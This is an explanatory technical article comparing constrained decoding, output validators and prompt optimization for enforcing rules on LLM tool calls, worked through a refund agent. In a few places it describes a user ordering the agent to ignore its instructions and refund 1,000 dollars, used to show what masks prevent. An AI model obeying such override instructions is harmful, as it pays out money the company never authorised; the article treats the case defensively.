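# Grammar-constrained decoding, output validators and constrained prompt optimization compared

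## Three points at which a rule can be imposed

Grammar-constrained decoding, output validation and constrained prompt optimization are three ways of making a large language model's output obey a rule. Developers need them because programs now act directly on what models write. A misplaced comma or wrong figure that a human reader might overlook can crash a payment system or make it pay the wrong sum. Prompt optimization changes the written instructions the model receives before it generates text. Constrained decoding restricts each small piece of text as the model produces it. A validator inspects the finished text before another program uses it.

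### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model works in, often a fragment of a word, and the full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Willard and Louf (2023) ran the tests in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* on GPT-2, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

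The prompt is the text given to the network. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, works through the prompt "So long and thanks for" with the vocabulary cut down to four words. The network gives each word a raw score, called a logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four. For "all", that is 3.32 divided by 7.49, or .44. The probabilities of the other three words are .33, .15 and .08.

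The software now draws one word at random with those odds. Suppose it draws "all". It appends the word to the prompt and runs the network again on the longer text, which yields new probabilities, with "the" at .77. The loop continues until the software draws a special end-of-text token or the text reaches the developer's length limit. The basic loop only appends, so a bad token early on stays in the output and influences everything after it.

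Softmax also never returns exactly zero. Developers can sharpen the probabilities by lowering the temperature, a number by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to .59, and at 0.1 it reaches .95. Jurafsky and Martin list the probability of "that" at 0.1 as 0, but this is a rounded figure, and the actual value is about four in a hundred million. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p sampling, discard the least likely tokens before the draw. Because they discard by probability, a token that breaks the developer's rule can still be drawn whenever the model scores it highly. Greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one, can also select a token that breaks the rule. It makes the output repeatable for a given prompt, including any mistakes.

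### System prompts, tool calls and schemas

In a commercial application, the developer writes much of the prompt. This part, called the system prompt, sets the model's role and tone and usually states the company's policies. The application inserts it before the user's message without showing it to the user. Jurafsky and Martin put the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words. The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, so an instruction such as "never refund more than 100 dollars" works by shifting the probabilities of later tokens. It can make a forbidden amount very unlikely, but the tokens for that amount remain in the vocabulary, so the model can still produce it.

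A model produces only text, so it cannot pay a refund itself. The developer gives it access to tools, which are functions in the application's own code, and the model outputs a tool call: a structured request that names one of the functions and supplies its arguments. In the arrangement that Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out, the model never runs anything on its own, and the application's code (or, for a few tools, Anthropic's servers) carries out the request. An agent is a system that repeats this cycle until it has finished a task. OpenAI's *Function calling*, which has refunds for lost orders among its sample tools, breaks the cycle into five steps:

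1. The application sends the prompt along with a list of available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application's code executes the call.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes a final answer or makes further calls.

Between steps 2 and 3 the call exists as text and has had no effect on the world, which leaves room for a check.

Tool calls are usually written in JSON, a plain-text notation for data that consists of named fields holding numbers, strings, lists and a few other types. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values that a piece of JSON may contain, usually written in JSON Schema. A developer can use it to require a field, restrict a field to a fixed list of values, or forbid any field that the schema does not mention. Because a schema is data and contains no program code, it cannot express some relationships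 between data elements, according to JSON Schema's *What is a schema?*. The same page says that complex formats will likely need two rounds of validation, one for structure and one for meaning, with the second probably written in a general-purpose programming language.

A schema also enforces nothing until software applies it. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, where they act as prompt text, and describes compliance as "best effort" unless the developer turns on strict mode. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Thinking Before Constraining* that tool calls come from the same token-by-token loop as any other text, so nothing in ordinary generation guarantees their structure. Even small errors in a tool call can break a program. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking system needs the number 2 for its passenger count but might receive the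 string "2" or the word "two".

### Where the three methods act

Constrained decoding acts after the network has computed its scores and before the software draws a token. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the general procedure. A completion engine takes the text so far and tests whether each token in the vocabulary would be a valid continuation. It returns a mask, a list with a one for each allowed token and a zero for every other token, and the software sets the probability of each disallowed token to zero. As *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains, inference software does this by replacing the token's logit with minus infinity, the only score that softmax turns into exactly zero.

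Suppose a rule forbade the word "all" in the textbook example. The mask would remove its .44, and the remaining three words would share the whole probability at .59, .26 and .15. The model's weights and the prompt don't change. Willard and Louf's masked loop adds two lines to the ordinary loop, one to build the mask and one to multiply it in. The hard part is building the mask quickly enough. The main tools are Outlines (Willard and Louf's library), Guidance, XGrammar and LMQL. LMQL is a query language, and according to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), its software compiles a query's conditions into masks.

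Validation checks the output after the generation loop finishes, without changing the loop itself. The validator may be a few lines of ordinary code, a database lookup or a second model, and it either accepts or rejects the output. After a rejection, the application can withhold the output or call the model again, usually with the error message added to the prompt. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main open-source tools, including Guardrails AI, which wraps a model in developer-written checks, and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, which steers whole conversations along scripted paths.

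Prompt optimization happens before the system is deployed. Much of the standard advice on controlling agents concerns prompt wording. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, for instance, recommends strengthening the prompt with clear policies and examples if an agent offers a refund it should not. A prompt optimizer automates that work. It proposes candidate prompts, runs them on example tasks, scores the results and keeps the best. The constrained version also measures how often each candidate leads to a violation and discards those above a set limit. The best-known tool is DSPy, which Jurafsky and Martin cite for choosing the worked examples that most improve a prompt's score. The search produces only a prompt, so the deployed model still runs the ordinary decoding loop, with every token in the vocabulary available.

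### A refund call and its four rules

A customer-service agent that handles refunds is an example that can be used to compare all three methods. Such agents are already sold commercially. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported that Amazon Web Services announced additions to its customer-service agents on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit an agent, because it takes judgment and involves exceptions. The guide also includes a diagram of an attack in which a user orders such an agent to ignore its instructions and send 1,000 dollars to the user's account.

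Suppose that a customer paid 60 dollars for a kettle and it arrived cracked. After a short conversation the support agent emits this call:

```json
{"action": "refund", "amount": 60, "note": "Kettle arrived cracked. Photo received."}
```

The call has no field for the customer's identity. The application already knows whose conversation it is handling, and OpenAI advises developers to pass known values in code instead of having the model fill them in. The company wants every call to satisfy four rules:

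- Rule 1: the call is valid JSON, and its action comes from a fixed list (here "refund", "store_credit" or "escalate", which hands the case to a person).
- Rule 2: the amount is at most 100 dollars.
- Rule 3: the amount is no more than this customer paid.
- Rule 4: the note reveals nobody else's private information.

The text of the call is enough to check Rules 1 and 2, and the test is the same for every customer. Rule 3 also compares two numbers, but one of them is stored in a payment database and varies by customer. A 90-dollar refund for the kettle would satisfy Rule 2 but break Rule 3.

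Rule 4 is harder to specify. A note reading "same fault as the Hendersons at number 14" breaks it, unless the customer is one of the Hendersons. OpenAI recommends filtering model output for personal information, but these filters look for any personal data, and a customer's own address in their own file breaks no rule. Whether a sentence reveals something private can also depend on what the reader already knows.

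A call may satisfy all four rules and still be a mistake. The kettle might be fine.

### Four grades of assurance

Vendors and researchers use words like "enforce" and "guarantee" for promises of very different strength. In their criticism of existing guardrails, Dong and colleagues argue that purely empirical measures may improve performance but cannot lead to guarantees. They call for certified bounds, either statistical or deterministic. Comparing the three methods requires a slightly finer scale, with four grades.

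| Grade | What the promise covers | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| By construction | Every completed output | That the formal rule matches the intended one, and that the software applies it correctly at every step |
| Checked before release | Every released output | That the check is correct, its data are current, and no output can bypass it |
| Statistical | The average violation rate over inputs like those sampled, at a stated confidence | That the sample resembles real use, that someone counted violations correctly, and that model and prompt have not changed since |
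| Measured on a test set | The average violation rate over the test inputs | That the count is correct; for any wider conclusion, that real inputs resemble the test set |

A rule holds by construction when the procedure cannot produce a violation, however hostile the user's message is. Anthropic makes this kind of promise for its strict mode, under which the booking system always receives the number 2. The word "completed" in the table matters because a length limit can cut off a call halfway through and leave invalid JSON.

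When output is checked before release, the model may still produce violations, but the guarantee is that none are released. A person can do the checking, as in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, which describes a run that pauses at a sensitive tool call until somebody approves or rejects it. The guarantee holds only if the system fails closed, meaning that it releases nothing when the check breaks down or cannot run. A system that fails open releases the output anyway and so loses the guarantee. An inexact check also weakens the guarantee, because some outputs that pass may still violate the rule. Dong and colleagues make this objection to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, whose verdicts depend on how well a language model has understood the categories it is sorting by.

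A statistical assurance limits the estimated rate of violations but can't guarantee that any single call follows the rule. Suppose a company draws 300 past conversations at random, runs its agent on them and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were 1 percent, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is .049). The company can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. An agent that issues 100,000 refund calls a month could still commit almost 1,000 violations in that time. The figure also applies only to conversations like the 300 in the sample, and someone trying to cheat the agent will probably write something unlike them.

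The calculation above no longer applies if the company tried several hundred prompts on those 300 conversations and kept the one with the best score, because that prompt's clean record may be partly luck. The company could then report only that it measured zero violations in 300 test cases. To make a statistical claim, it would have to settle on the prompt first and then test it on conversations that weren't used to choose it.

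## Computing the allowed tokens at each step

The set of allowed tokens changes every time the text grows, so the software needs a new mask at every step. Testing the whole vocabulary each time is slow. Software that also rereads the output from its beginning, as the Guidance library did in 2023, slows down further as the text gets longer. Willard and Louf's method, the basis of Outlines, avoids both problems by doing nearly all of the computation once, before generation starts.

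### From a pattern to an index

The method begins with a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings. In this notation, `[0-9]` stands for any one digit, a question mark makes the item before it optional, and a vertical bar separates alternatives. Standard software can convert a regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and character. One state is the start, and one or more are accepting. A string matches the expression if reading it character by character leads from the start state to an accepting state.

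The allowed continuations depend only on the automaton's current state, so two unfinished outputs that reach the same state can continue in the same ways. The software therefore never has to reread the earlier text, and it can compute the allowed tokens for every state in advance.

Willard and Louf's procedure builds an index from each automaton state to the tokens allowed there. For each token in the vocabulary, it starts from every state that can read the token's first character and runs the token through the automaton one character at a time. If the automaton has no transition for some character, the procedure drops that combination of token and starting state. Otherwise, it adds the token to the starting state's list. It tries every possible starting state because a token can appear in the middle of a match as well as at its beginning.

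Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, state the condition more strictly. They call a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. A token is allowed only if it ends in a live state:

allowed(q) = { w in V : δ*(q, w) is live }

Here q is the current state, V is the vocabulary, and δ*(q, w) is the state that the automaton reaches from q after reading the whole token w. Without this condition the mask could let the model into a corner from which no valid output exists. A second table stores δ*(q, w) itself, so the software can find the next state without reading the token again. Generation then repeats four steps:

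1. Look up the current state's allowed tokens and mask the rest.
2. Rescale the remaining probabilities.
3. Draw a token.
4. Look up the state to which that token leads.

The end-of-text token is allowed only in accepting states, so the model cannot stop halfway through a match. Looking up a state's allowed tokens in a hash table takes about the same time on average however large the vocabulary is. The table must be built in advance, and the work and memory this takes grow with the number of states. Luan and colleagues' automaton for valid email addresses has 43 states, and the one for color codes in web style sheets has 1,309.

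In one demonstration, Willard and Louf asked a version of GPT-2 what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a mask, the model wrote that he was born in about 1895 near Paris. With a mask that allowed only 19 followed by two digits, it answered 1952, which fits the pattern but is wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

### Rule 2 worked by hand

Rule 2 of the refund example caps the amount at 100 dollars. For whole-dollar amounts from 1 upward, followed by the comma that ends the field, this regular expression states it:

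```
(100|[1-9][0-9]?),
```

The pattern expresses the numerical limit as a rule about digits. It doesn't allow letters, so it rejects `1e3`, which is a valid way to write 1,000 in JSON.

Suppose the vocabulary has only seven ordinary tokens: 0, 1, 6, 10, 100, 1000 and the comma. The automaton needs six states, and the preparation step produces this index:

| State | Text read so far | Allowed tokens and the state each leads to |
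|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 1 → B, 6 → C, 10 → D, 100 → E |
| B | 1 | 0 → D, 1 → E, 6 → E, comma → F |
| C | a single digit from 2 to 9 | 0 → E, 1 → E, 6 → E, comma → F |
| D | 10 | 0 → E, comma → F |
| E | 100, or a two-digit number other than 10 | comma → F |
| F | a complete amount and its comma | end of text |

In a full refund call, the pattern would continue from F into the note field. To fill in the first row, the software runs each token from state A. The token 1000 moves to B on its 1, to D on the first zero and to E on the second. State E has no transition for another digit, so the software leaves 1000 out of that row.

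The rule applies to the characters, however the model divides them into tokens. Banning only the token 1000 would not enforce it, since the model could write 100 and then 0. The automaton blocks this sequence too, because after 100 it is in state E, where only the comma is allowed.

Now suppose a user has talked the agent into refunding 1,000 dollars. At the start of the amount, the model gives 1000 a probability of .50, 100 a probability of .20 and 6 a probability of .16. The tokens 10 and 1 get .02 each, and 0 and the comma get .05 each. The mask removes 1000, 0 and the comma. Dividing the other four probabilities by their sum, .40, gives .50 for 100, .40 for 6, and .05 each for 10 and 1. The user's persuasion cannot produce a violation, but it can still distort the answer, since the most likely refund is now 100 dollars for a kettle that cost 60.

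Some parts of a structured output leave the model no choice. Every refund call opens with the characters `{"action": "`, yet the ordinary masked loop runs the whole network once for each token in them. *SGLang* (2023), which introduced a system for running programs that make many model calls, merges such chains of forced transitions into one, so the software can process all of the forced text in a single step. On a JSON test this raised throughput by a factor of 1.6. Rebuilding the automaton for every request, instead of preparing it once and reusing it for a batch, made throughput 2.4 times lower.

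The index works only if text grows from left to right. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill in many positions at once, drawing each token independently of the others. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) shows that this can produce invalid output. Both `1.` and `.1` are valid numbers, so a point is acceptable in either position, but a sampler that fills the two positions separately can produce `..`.

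Their solution keeps the automaton and changes the sampling. Working backward from the end of the text, the software computes the total probability of the valid ways to finish from each position and state. It then samples a complete path through the automaton in proportion to those totals. On BFCL-Live, a test of function calling, the method raised the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B from 63.9 to 71.5 percent with greedy decoding and from 22.3 to 69.0 percent with random sampling. It added less than 5 percent to the running time.

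### Why nested data needs a stack

A finite automaton can count only as far as its number of states. JSON allows lists inside lists to any depth, and every opening bracket needs a closing one. To handle `[[[` correctly, an automaton needs a state that means "three brackets open", and for any fixed number of states there is a text with more brackets than that. The refund call is flat, so a regular expression is enough for it. For JSON in general, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, use a context-free grammar, whose rules may refer to one another and to themselves. Three short rules describe lists of whole numbers nested to any depth:

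```
value  ::= number | list
list   ::= "[" value ("," value)* "]"
number ::= [0-9]+
```

A pushdown automaton can recognize such a grammar. In XGrammar's version, it consists of one small finite automaton per rule and a stack that records where to resume when a rule is complete. When a list contains another list, the pushdown automaton pushes its place in the outer list onto the stack and enters the rule for the inner one. At the end of the inner list, it pops that place off the stack and continues from there. The stack can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many possible situations and no index can cover them all.

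XGrammar avoids this by dividing the vocabulary into tokens it can check in advance and tokens it must check while the model is running. Suppose the text so far is `[6` or `[[6`. In both cases the machine is inside a number, so the token `7` is valid, and the engine can work this out in advance from the top of the stack alone. The token `]]` is valid after `[[6` but not after `[6`, where only one bracket is open. To check it, the engine has to look deeper into the stack, which it can do only while the model is running.

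The engine works out in advance what can follow each rule, so it can reject some tokens without checking the stack. For example, the grammar allows only a comma or a closing bracket after a number in a list, so the engine can reject a letter such as x even though the number might end just before it. With the JSON grammar and the 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3.1, this step reduced the number of tokens that depended on the stack from 1,134 to 120.

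To save memory, the engine stores only the disallowed tokens when almost every token is allowed, as inside a text string, and only the allowed tokens when almost none are. This cut storage from 160 MB to 0.46 MB. To save time, the engine computes masks on the CPU while the network runs on the GPU, so the mask is usually ready before the network finishes.

The XGrammar paper measures how much each idea contributes. A plain pushdown automaton took 65.8 milliseconds to compute one JSON mask. Merging redundant nodes cut this to 38.3 milliseconds, and deciding the validity of most tokens in advance cut it to 0.154 milliseconds. Folding small rules into larger ones and rejecting tokens like the x above reduced it to 0.018 milliseconds. In a complete system running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, generation took 6.2 milliseconds per token without the mask and 6.3 with it. The share of syntactically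 correct function calls rose from 62 to 100 percent.

### When tokens and grammar symbols do not line up

Before a program is parsed, a tool called a lexer usually groups its characters into symbols, such as names, numbers and operators. The parser then checks the order of these symbols. A language model's tokens divide the text differently. In an example from Willard and Louf, one token in the Python line `def foo(): pass` is `oo(`, which contains the end of a name and the bracket that opens the parameter list.

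In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) regard this mismatch as the main source of complexity in building an engine. Their engine, GreatGramma, prepares a table of the symbol sequences each token could produce from each lexer state. In their small example, the symbol B is an `a` followed by `b`s, the symbol C is an `a` followed by `c`s, and the grammar requires B and C to alternate. From the start, the token `aba` completes one B and begins a second symbol, which could be either B or C. Only C can follow B, so the token is allowed, but the mask must exclude `b` at the next step.

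Many tokens produce the same sequence of symbols. GreatGramma therefore inverts the table, tests each sequence against the grammar once, and allows all the tokens that belong to the valid ones. It lists only sequences that some token in the vocabulary can actually produce. An earlier engine, SynCode, lists every sequence up to a fixed length, and its preparation takes much longer as a result. Park and colleagues timed both, along with Outlines, on a simplified grammar of Python:

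| Engine | Preparation (32,000 tokens) | Delay per token (32,000 tokens) | Preparation (128,256 tokens) | Delay per token (128,256 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 4.9 s | 3,245 ms | 4.9 s | 13,168 ms |
| SynCode | 768 s | 62 ms | 2,789 s | 71 ms |
| GreatGramma | 35 s | 7 ms | 171 s | 30 ms |

The delays for Outlines come from its mode for full grammars, which tests each token while the model is running, not from its index for regular expressions. But 13 seconds per token is too slow to be usable, and SynCode's 46 minutes of preparation is too long if the grammar changes from one request to the next.

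Misalignment also causes errors. SynCode wrongly masked valid tokens in the Go programs that Park and colleagues tested. XGrammar has no separate lexer because its automaton reads bytes, but it ran on none of their three grammars. It failed to compile the Java grammar, and it crashed or looped endlessly on Go and Python. GreatGramma's lexer always takes the longest possible symbol, so it misreads the `>>` at the end of Java's `List<List<T>>` as a single operator.

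Preparation time matters most for agents. One request may offer the model hundreds of tools and the next a different set, so an engine can seldom reuse a complete grammar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses parts of grammars instead. The engine computes a fingerprint from the structure of each part and reuses the stored mask when the same fingerprint appears in another grammar. If the surrounding rules differ, it rechecks only the tokens that those rules could affect. It computes most masks only when generation first reaches the state that needs them, but it prepares a fixed number of those that are slowest to compute earlier, while the model is still processing the prompt. Li and colleagues report compilation more than six times faster than in earlier engines.

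XGrammar-2 can also change grammars partway through an output. The model writes freely until it produces a registered tag, such as `<function=refund>`. The mask then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments, and when the arguments are complete, the model returns to free text. Nguyen and colleagues use a similar switch to let a model reason before it answers, turning the mask on when the model produces a trigger, such as an opening brace or the end-of-text token.

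How much a mask slows generation now depends mostly on the model. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran XGrammar 0.2.3 with two models on database queries. With the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, masking reduced the speed of a single request from 5.221 to 5.217 tokens per second. With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 32 simultaneous requests, it reduced speed by 15 percent, from 2,374 to 2,009 tokens per second. A small model probably finishes each step too quickly for the mask to be computed in the meantime.

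Speed comparisons do not measure how much of a schema an engine can handle, so *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) scores coverage and compliance separately. It tests six engines on schemas from various sources.

### LMQL and Guidance

Regular expressions and grammars are awkward to write for conditions such as "fewer than 20 words". LMQL, which Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022), in *Prompting Is Programming*, introduced, accepts such conditions directly. An LMQL query for part of the refund task could look like this:

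```
argmax
    "The customer's kettle arrived cracked.\n"
    "Action: [ACTION]\n"
    "Note for the file: [NOTE]"
from "EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B"
where
    ACTION in ["refund", "store_credit", "escalate"]
    and len(words(NOTE)) < 20
    and STOPS_AT(NOTE, ".")
```

The first line selects greedy decoding. The text in quotation marks goes into the prompt. At each name in square brackets, the model generates text, which LMQL stores under that name. The where-clause sets conditions on the generated text.

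One of the paper's queries asks the model to name an expert on the circumference of the earth and then inserts that name into the next question. Without conditions on the name, GPT-2's suggestions included "a physicist" but also "actually Mother Earth herself?", which would be a poor start to the next sentence. The where-clause limits the name to three words and stops generation at a full stop.

LMQL has to evaluate these conditions while the text is unfinished, when their values can still change. For example, a five-word note has fewer than 20 words, but it may later reach 20. LMQL therefore computes both the current value of a condition and whether that value is final. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls these the value semantics and the final semantics. The table applies them to the query above and to an added condition, a minimum length for the note.

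| Condition | Unfinished text | Value now | Final? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action is on the list | `ref` | false | no | keep going, since `refund` is still possible |
| Action is on the list | `rex` | false | yes | remove the token that leads here |
| Note has fewer than 20 words | 5 words | true | no | keep going |
| Note has fewer than 20 words | 20 words | false | yes | remove the token that leads here |
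| Note has more than 10 characters | 4 characters | false | no | keep going, but do not let the note end |
| Note has more than 10 characters | 12 characters | true | yes | stop checking this condition |

The decoder has to exclude a token only when it would make a condition permanently false. LMQL finds such tokens with what it calls a follow map, which evaluates how adding a given token would affect each condition. Rule 2 also fits this scheme. For a whole-dollar amount, 10 satisfies the limit for now, but more digits could still break it. A value of 1000 breaks the limit permanently, because more digits can only make the number larger.

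Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that early pruning and scripting cut the cost of using paid models by 26 to 85 percent, because programs call the model less often. However, LMQL itself processed individual tokens slowly, which is partly why *SGLang* leaves it out of several benchmarks.

Guidance achieves much the same from within an ordinary Python program. It offers three main operations on text: append a fixed string, have the model generate a passage, or have the model select from a list of options. A program for the refund call could proceed as follows:

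1. Append `{"action": "` as fixed text.
2. Have the model select "refund", "store_credit" or "escalate".
3. If the selection is "refund", append the name of the amount field and have the model generate digits under the pattern for Rule 2. If it is "escalate", skip the amount.
4. Append the name of the note field, have the model write the note up to the closing quotation mark, and append the final brace.

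The network processes the fixed parts like prompt text instead of generating them, so it cannot introduce errors into them. Between steps, the program can run any Python code, including a database lookup. Guidance no longer uses the repeated matching that made it slow in 2023, and according to Dang and Ermon it now relies on context-free grammars.

All of these tools need access to the model's scores at every step, which developers have when they run an open model. Developers who use a closed model through the vendor's API are limited to the constraints the vendor offers, such as strict modes for tool calls.

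Of the four tools, XGrammar shows the clearest signs of current development. Li and colleagues have built its second version into SGLang and vLLM, two open-source systems for running models. Other work still builds on Outlines, including Litelines, the library Nguyen and colleagues used in their experiments. Dang and Ermon list Guidance, XGrammar and SGLang as the frameworks that have made constrained decoding standard. Zhang and colleagues compare their design with LMQL's, but their system runs on XGrammar.

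### Masks that depend on program state

No fixed pattern can state Rule 3, which limits the refund to what this customer paid. But the application can look up the payment before generation begins and write the pattern for that one request. For the 60-dollar kettle, the pattern becomes:

```
(60|[1-5][0-9]?|[6-9]),
```

With the seven-token vocabulary, the first mask now removes 100 as well as 1000. The remaining probabilities rescale to .80 for 6 and .10 each for 10 and 1. If the model draws 6, the next mask allows only 0 and the comma, so the refund is either $60 or $6. The masks now guarantee rule 3, as long as the payment record is right.

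The case is harder if the limit depends on something the model writes. Suppose the customer bought a kettle for 60 dollars and a toaster for 35, and the call has an extra field for the order number. The software must wait until the model has completed that field, then look up the order and build the pattern for the amount. The schema must therefore put the order number before the amount.

Zhang and colleagues' decode-time grammars generalize this procedure to program code. The software records everything the generated code may refer to at a given point, such as declared variables, database columns or the options of a command. When generation reaches a slot in the grammar where a reference belongs, the software fills the slot with the names recorded so far, compiles the result and applies the mask. When the model declares a new variable, the software adds it to the record, and later slots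 include it. The software must also put the list of names in brackets and escape special characters, because a stray vertical bar could split the rule and admit strings that are not on the list.

The method aims to prevent what Zhang and colleagues call ghost references, which are well-formed names for things that do not exist. In one test, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote a matrix multiplication in TileLang, a language for programming graphics processors. A grammar that accepted any identifier allowed 32,451 tokens at the first step of a reference, and the model used an undeclared variable. When the allowed identifiers came from the record of declared variables, only those variables remained as options.

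No fixed, finite collection of grammars could list exactly the names each program has declared. Programs can declare infinitely many different sets of names, but a finite collection of grammars provides only finitely many lists, so two different sets must share a list. For at least one of them, that list includes an undeclared name or omits a declared one.

Other systems analyze the code more deeply. Type-constrained decoding, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, checks whether an unfinished expression can still reach the type, or kind of value, that its position requires. For example, an expression that begins with a piece of text can still end up as a number if the code goes on to take the text's length. To keep the search manageable, the method gives up completeness, so it may block some valid programs. Monitor-Guided Decoding queries a code analyzer at set points and turns its suggestions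 into a mask.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared their mask with a better prompt and with retries. The same small Qwen3 model wrote 60 database queries, always with a description of the database in the prompt.

| Method | Correct results | Nonexistent columns | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70.0% | 11 | 22.9 |
| Valid columns listed in the prompt | 93.3% | 4 | 17.2 |
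| Up to four retries after an error | 90.0% | 5 | 40.0 |
| Mask limited to the table's columns | 100% | 0 | 6.6 |

The prompt closes most of the gap, but four nonexistent columns remain. The mask's perfect score is less informative than the zero in the next column of the table. The queries were simple, and the grammar appears to have supplied much of the wording that the model had to write itself under the other methods. A model can also pick the wrong column from those that exist.

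Larger models still have this problem. Without a mask, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the commands of a related language in all eight of its first TileLang programs. Retries also depend on an error message, which some software doesn't give. CMake, a tool for building programs, silently replaces a misspelled variable with an empty string, for example. Filling slots during generation reduced throughput by 10.6 to 17.8 percent compared with XGrammar alone.

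Zhang and colleagues also list properties that their record of names cannot guarantee in general, including whether a value is correct, whether a program ever finishes, and whether conditions on changing data hold. The last affects refunds because the sum still owed on an order falls with every payment. Suppose two agents handle separate conversations about the same kettle at the same time. Each looks up a balance of 60 dollars, builds its mask and issues a refund of 60 dollars. Both calls satisfy their masks, and the company pays out 120 dollars unless its software checks the balance again when it pays.

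## How masking changes the model's answers

A mask that guarantees valid outputs can also change how often the model gives each one, sometimes enough that an unlikely answer becomes the usual one.

### The distribution a mask should produce

The natural standard of comparison is the model's own distribution conditioned on the rule. To construct it, take every complete output the model could write, discard those that break the rule, and scale up the remaining probabilities by one common factor until they add up to 1:

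Q(w) = P(w) / P(L) if w is in L, and 0 otherwise

Here P(w) is the model's probability of writing the complete output w, L is the set of valid outputs, and P(L) is their total probability. Valid outputs keep their relative odds, so if one was twice as likely as another, it still is.

Masking one step at a time changes the relative probabilities of the model's valid outputs. Suppose a model can start with token a or token b. If it starts with a, its next token breaks the grammar 99 times in 100, but if it starts with b, it always finishes with a valid output.

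| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Ideal share | Share with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8% | 90% |
| b | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 92% | 10% |

The mask allows both tokens at the first step because each has at least one valid ending. The software samples `a` 90 percent of the time, and greedy decoding would choose it every time. After `a`, the mask removes the continuations that had 99 percent of the probability and leaves only the unlikely one.

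Something similar can happen in a refund call. Suppose a user has persuaded the model to refund 1,000 dollars. Let a be the action "refund" and b be "escalate". Under the ideal distribution, the model usually escalates the case to a person. The masked model usually writes "refund" first and then, because 1,000 is blocked, fills in a smaller amount, which is paid.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that the correct probability of a token is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would finish with a valid output. Masking replaces this chance with 1 whenever it is above zero. Calculating the chance exactly would require adding up the model's probabilities over all possible continuations, which is infeasible for a neural network.

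In one demonstration, the prompt asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and about 90 percent of the unmasked answers did. With a mask enforcing a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings starting with 1, only 30 percent of answers ended in 1. The model started with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the only valid string left was 00000.

The two distributions agree when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending. This depends partly on the vocabulary. In the earlier example of the persuaded agent, 1,000 was a single token, so the mask removed it in one step and 100 dollars ended up with a probability of .50. If the model instead has to write 1,000 as the token 100 followed by 0, the token 100 starts with a probability of .70, of which .50 belongs to the 1,000-dollar refund. The mask can't remove this token,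 since 100 dollars is a valid amount. Rescaling raises the token's probability to .78, and the next mask blocks the extra zero. If the other permitted amounts always end validly, the ideal probability for 100 dollars is still .50.

### What the repairs cost

The simplest way to sample from the ideal distribution is to generate without a mask, discard invalid outputs and try again with the same prompt. This procedure, called rejection sampling, is exact and takes 1/P(L) generations on average, or about 9 in the example with a and b. Demanding formats take far more. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated test files for the SQLite database engine, only 2 of 500 outputs fit the grammar.

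Park and colleagues' own fix, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and uses each output to improve the next. After each output, the software works backward through the text and records how much probability the mask removed at every step. One output beginning with "a" is enough to record that "a" rarely leads to an output the grammar allows, and from then on the software chooses "a" 8 percent of the time. Real outputs have many more branches, and the estimates improve only along paths the software has already sampled.

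Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per task from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On one string-editing task, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs, while plain masking produced 12. On another, ASAp's estimates converged slowly, and it produced 69 correct programs compared with 363 for plain masking.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which repeatedly revises one output. It starts with an output generated under the mask. Each step keeps an opening part of random length, regenerates the rest under the mask, and then accepts or rejects the new version. That choice depends on the model's own probabilities for the two versions, corrected for how often masked generation produces each. Every version is valid, so the process can stop at any time, but stopping early leaves some of the distortion. In the example with a and b, ten steps that each regenerate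 the whole output reduce the share of a from 90 to 34 percent, still well above the target of 8 percent.

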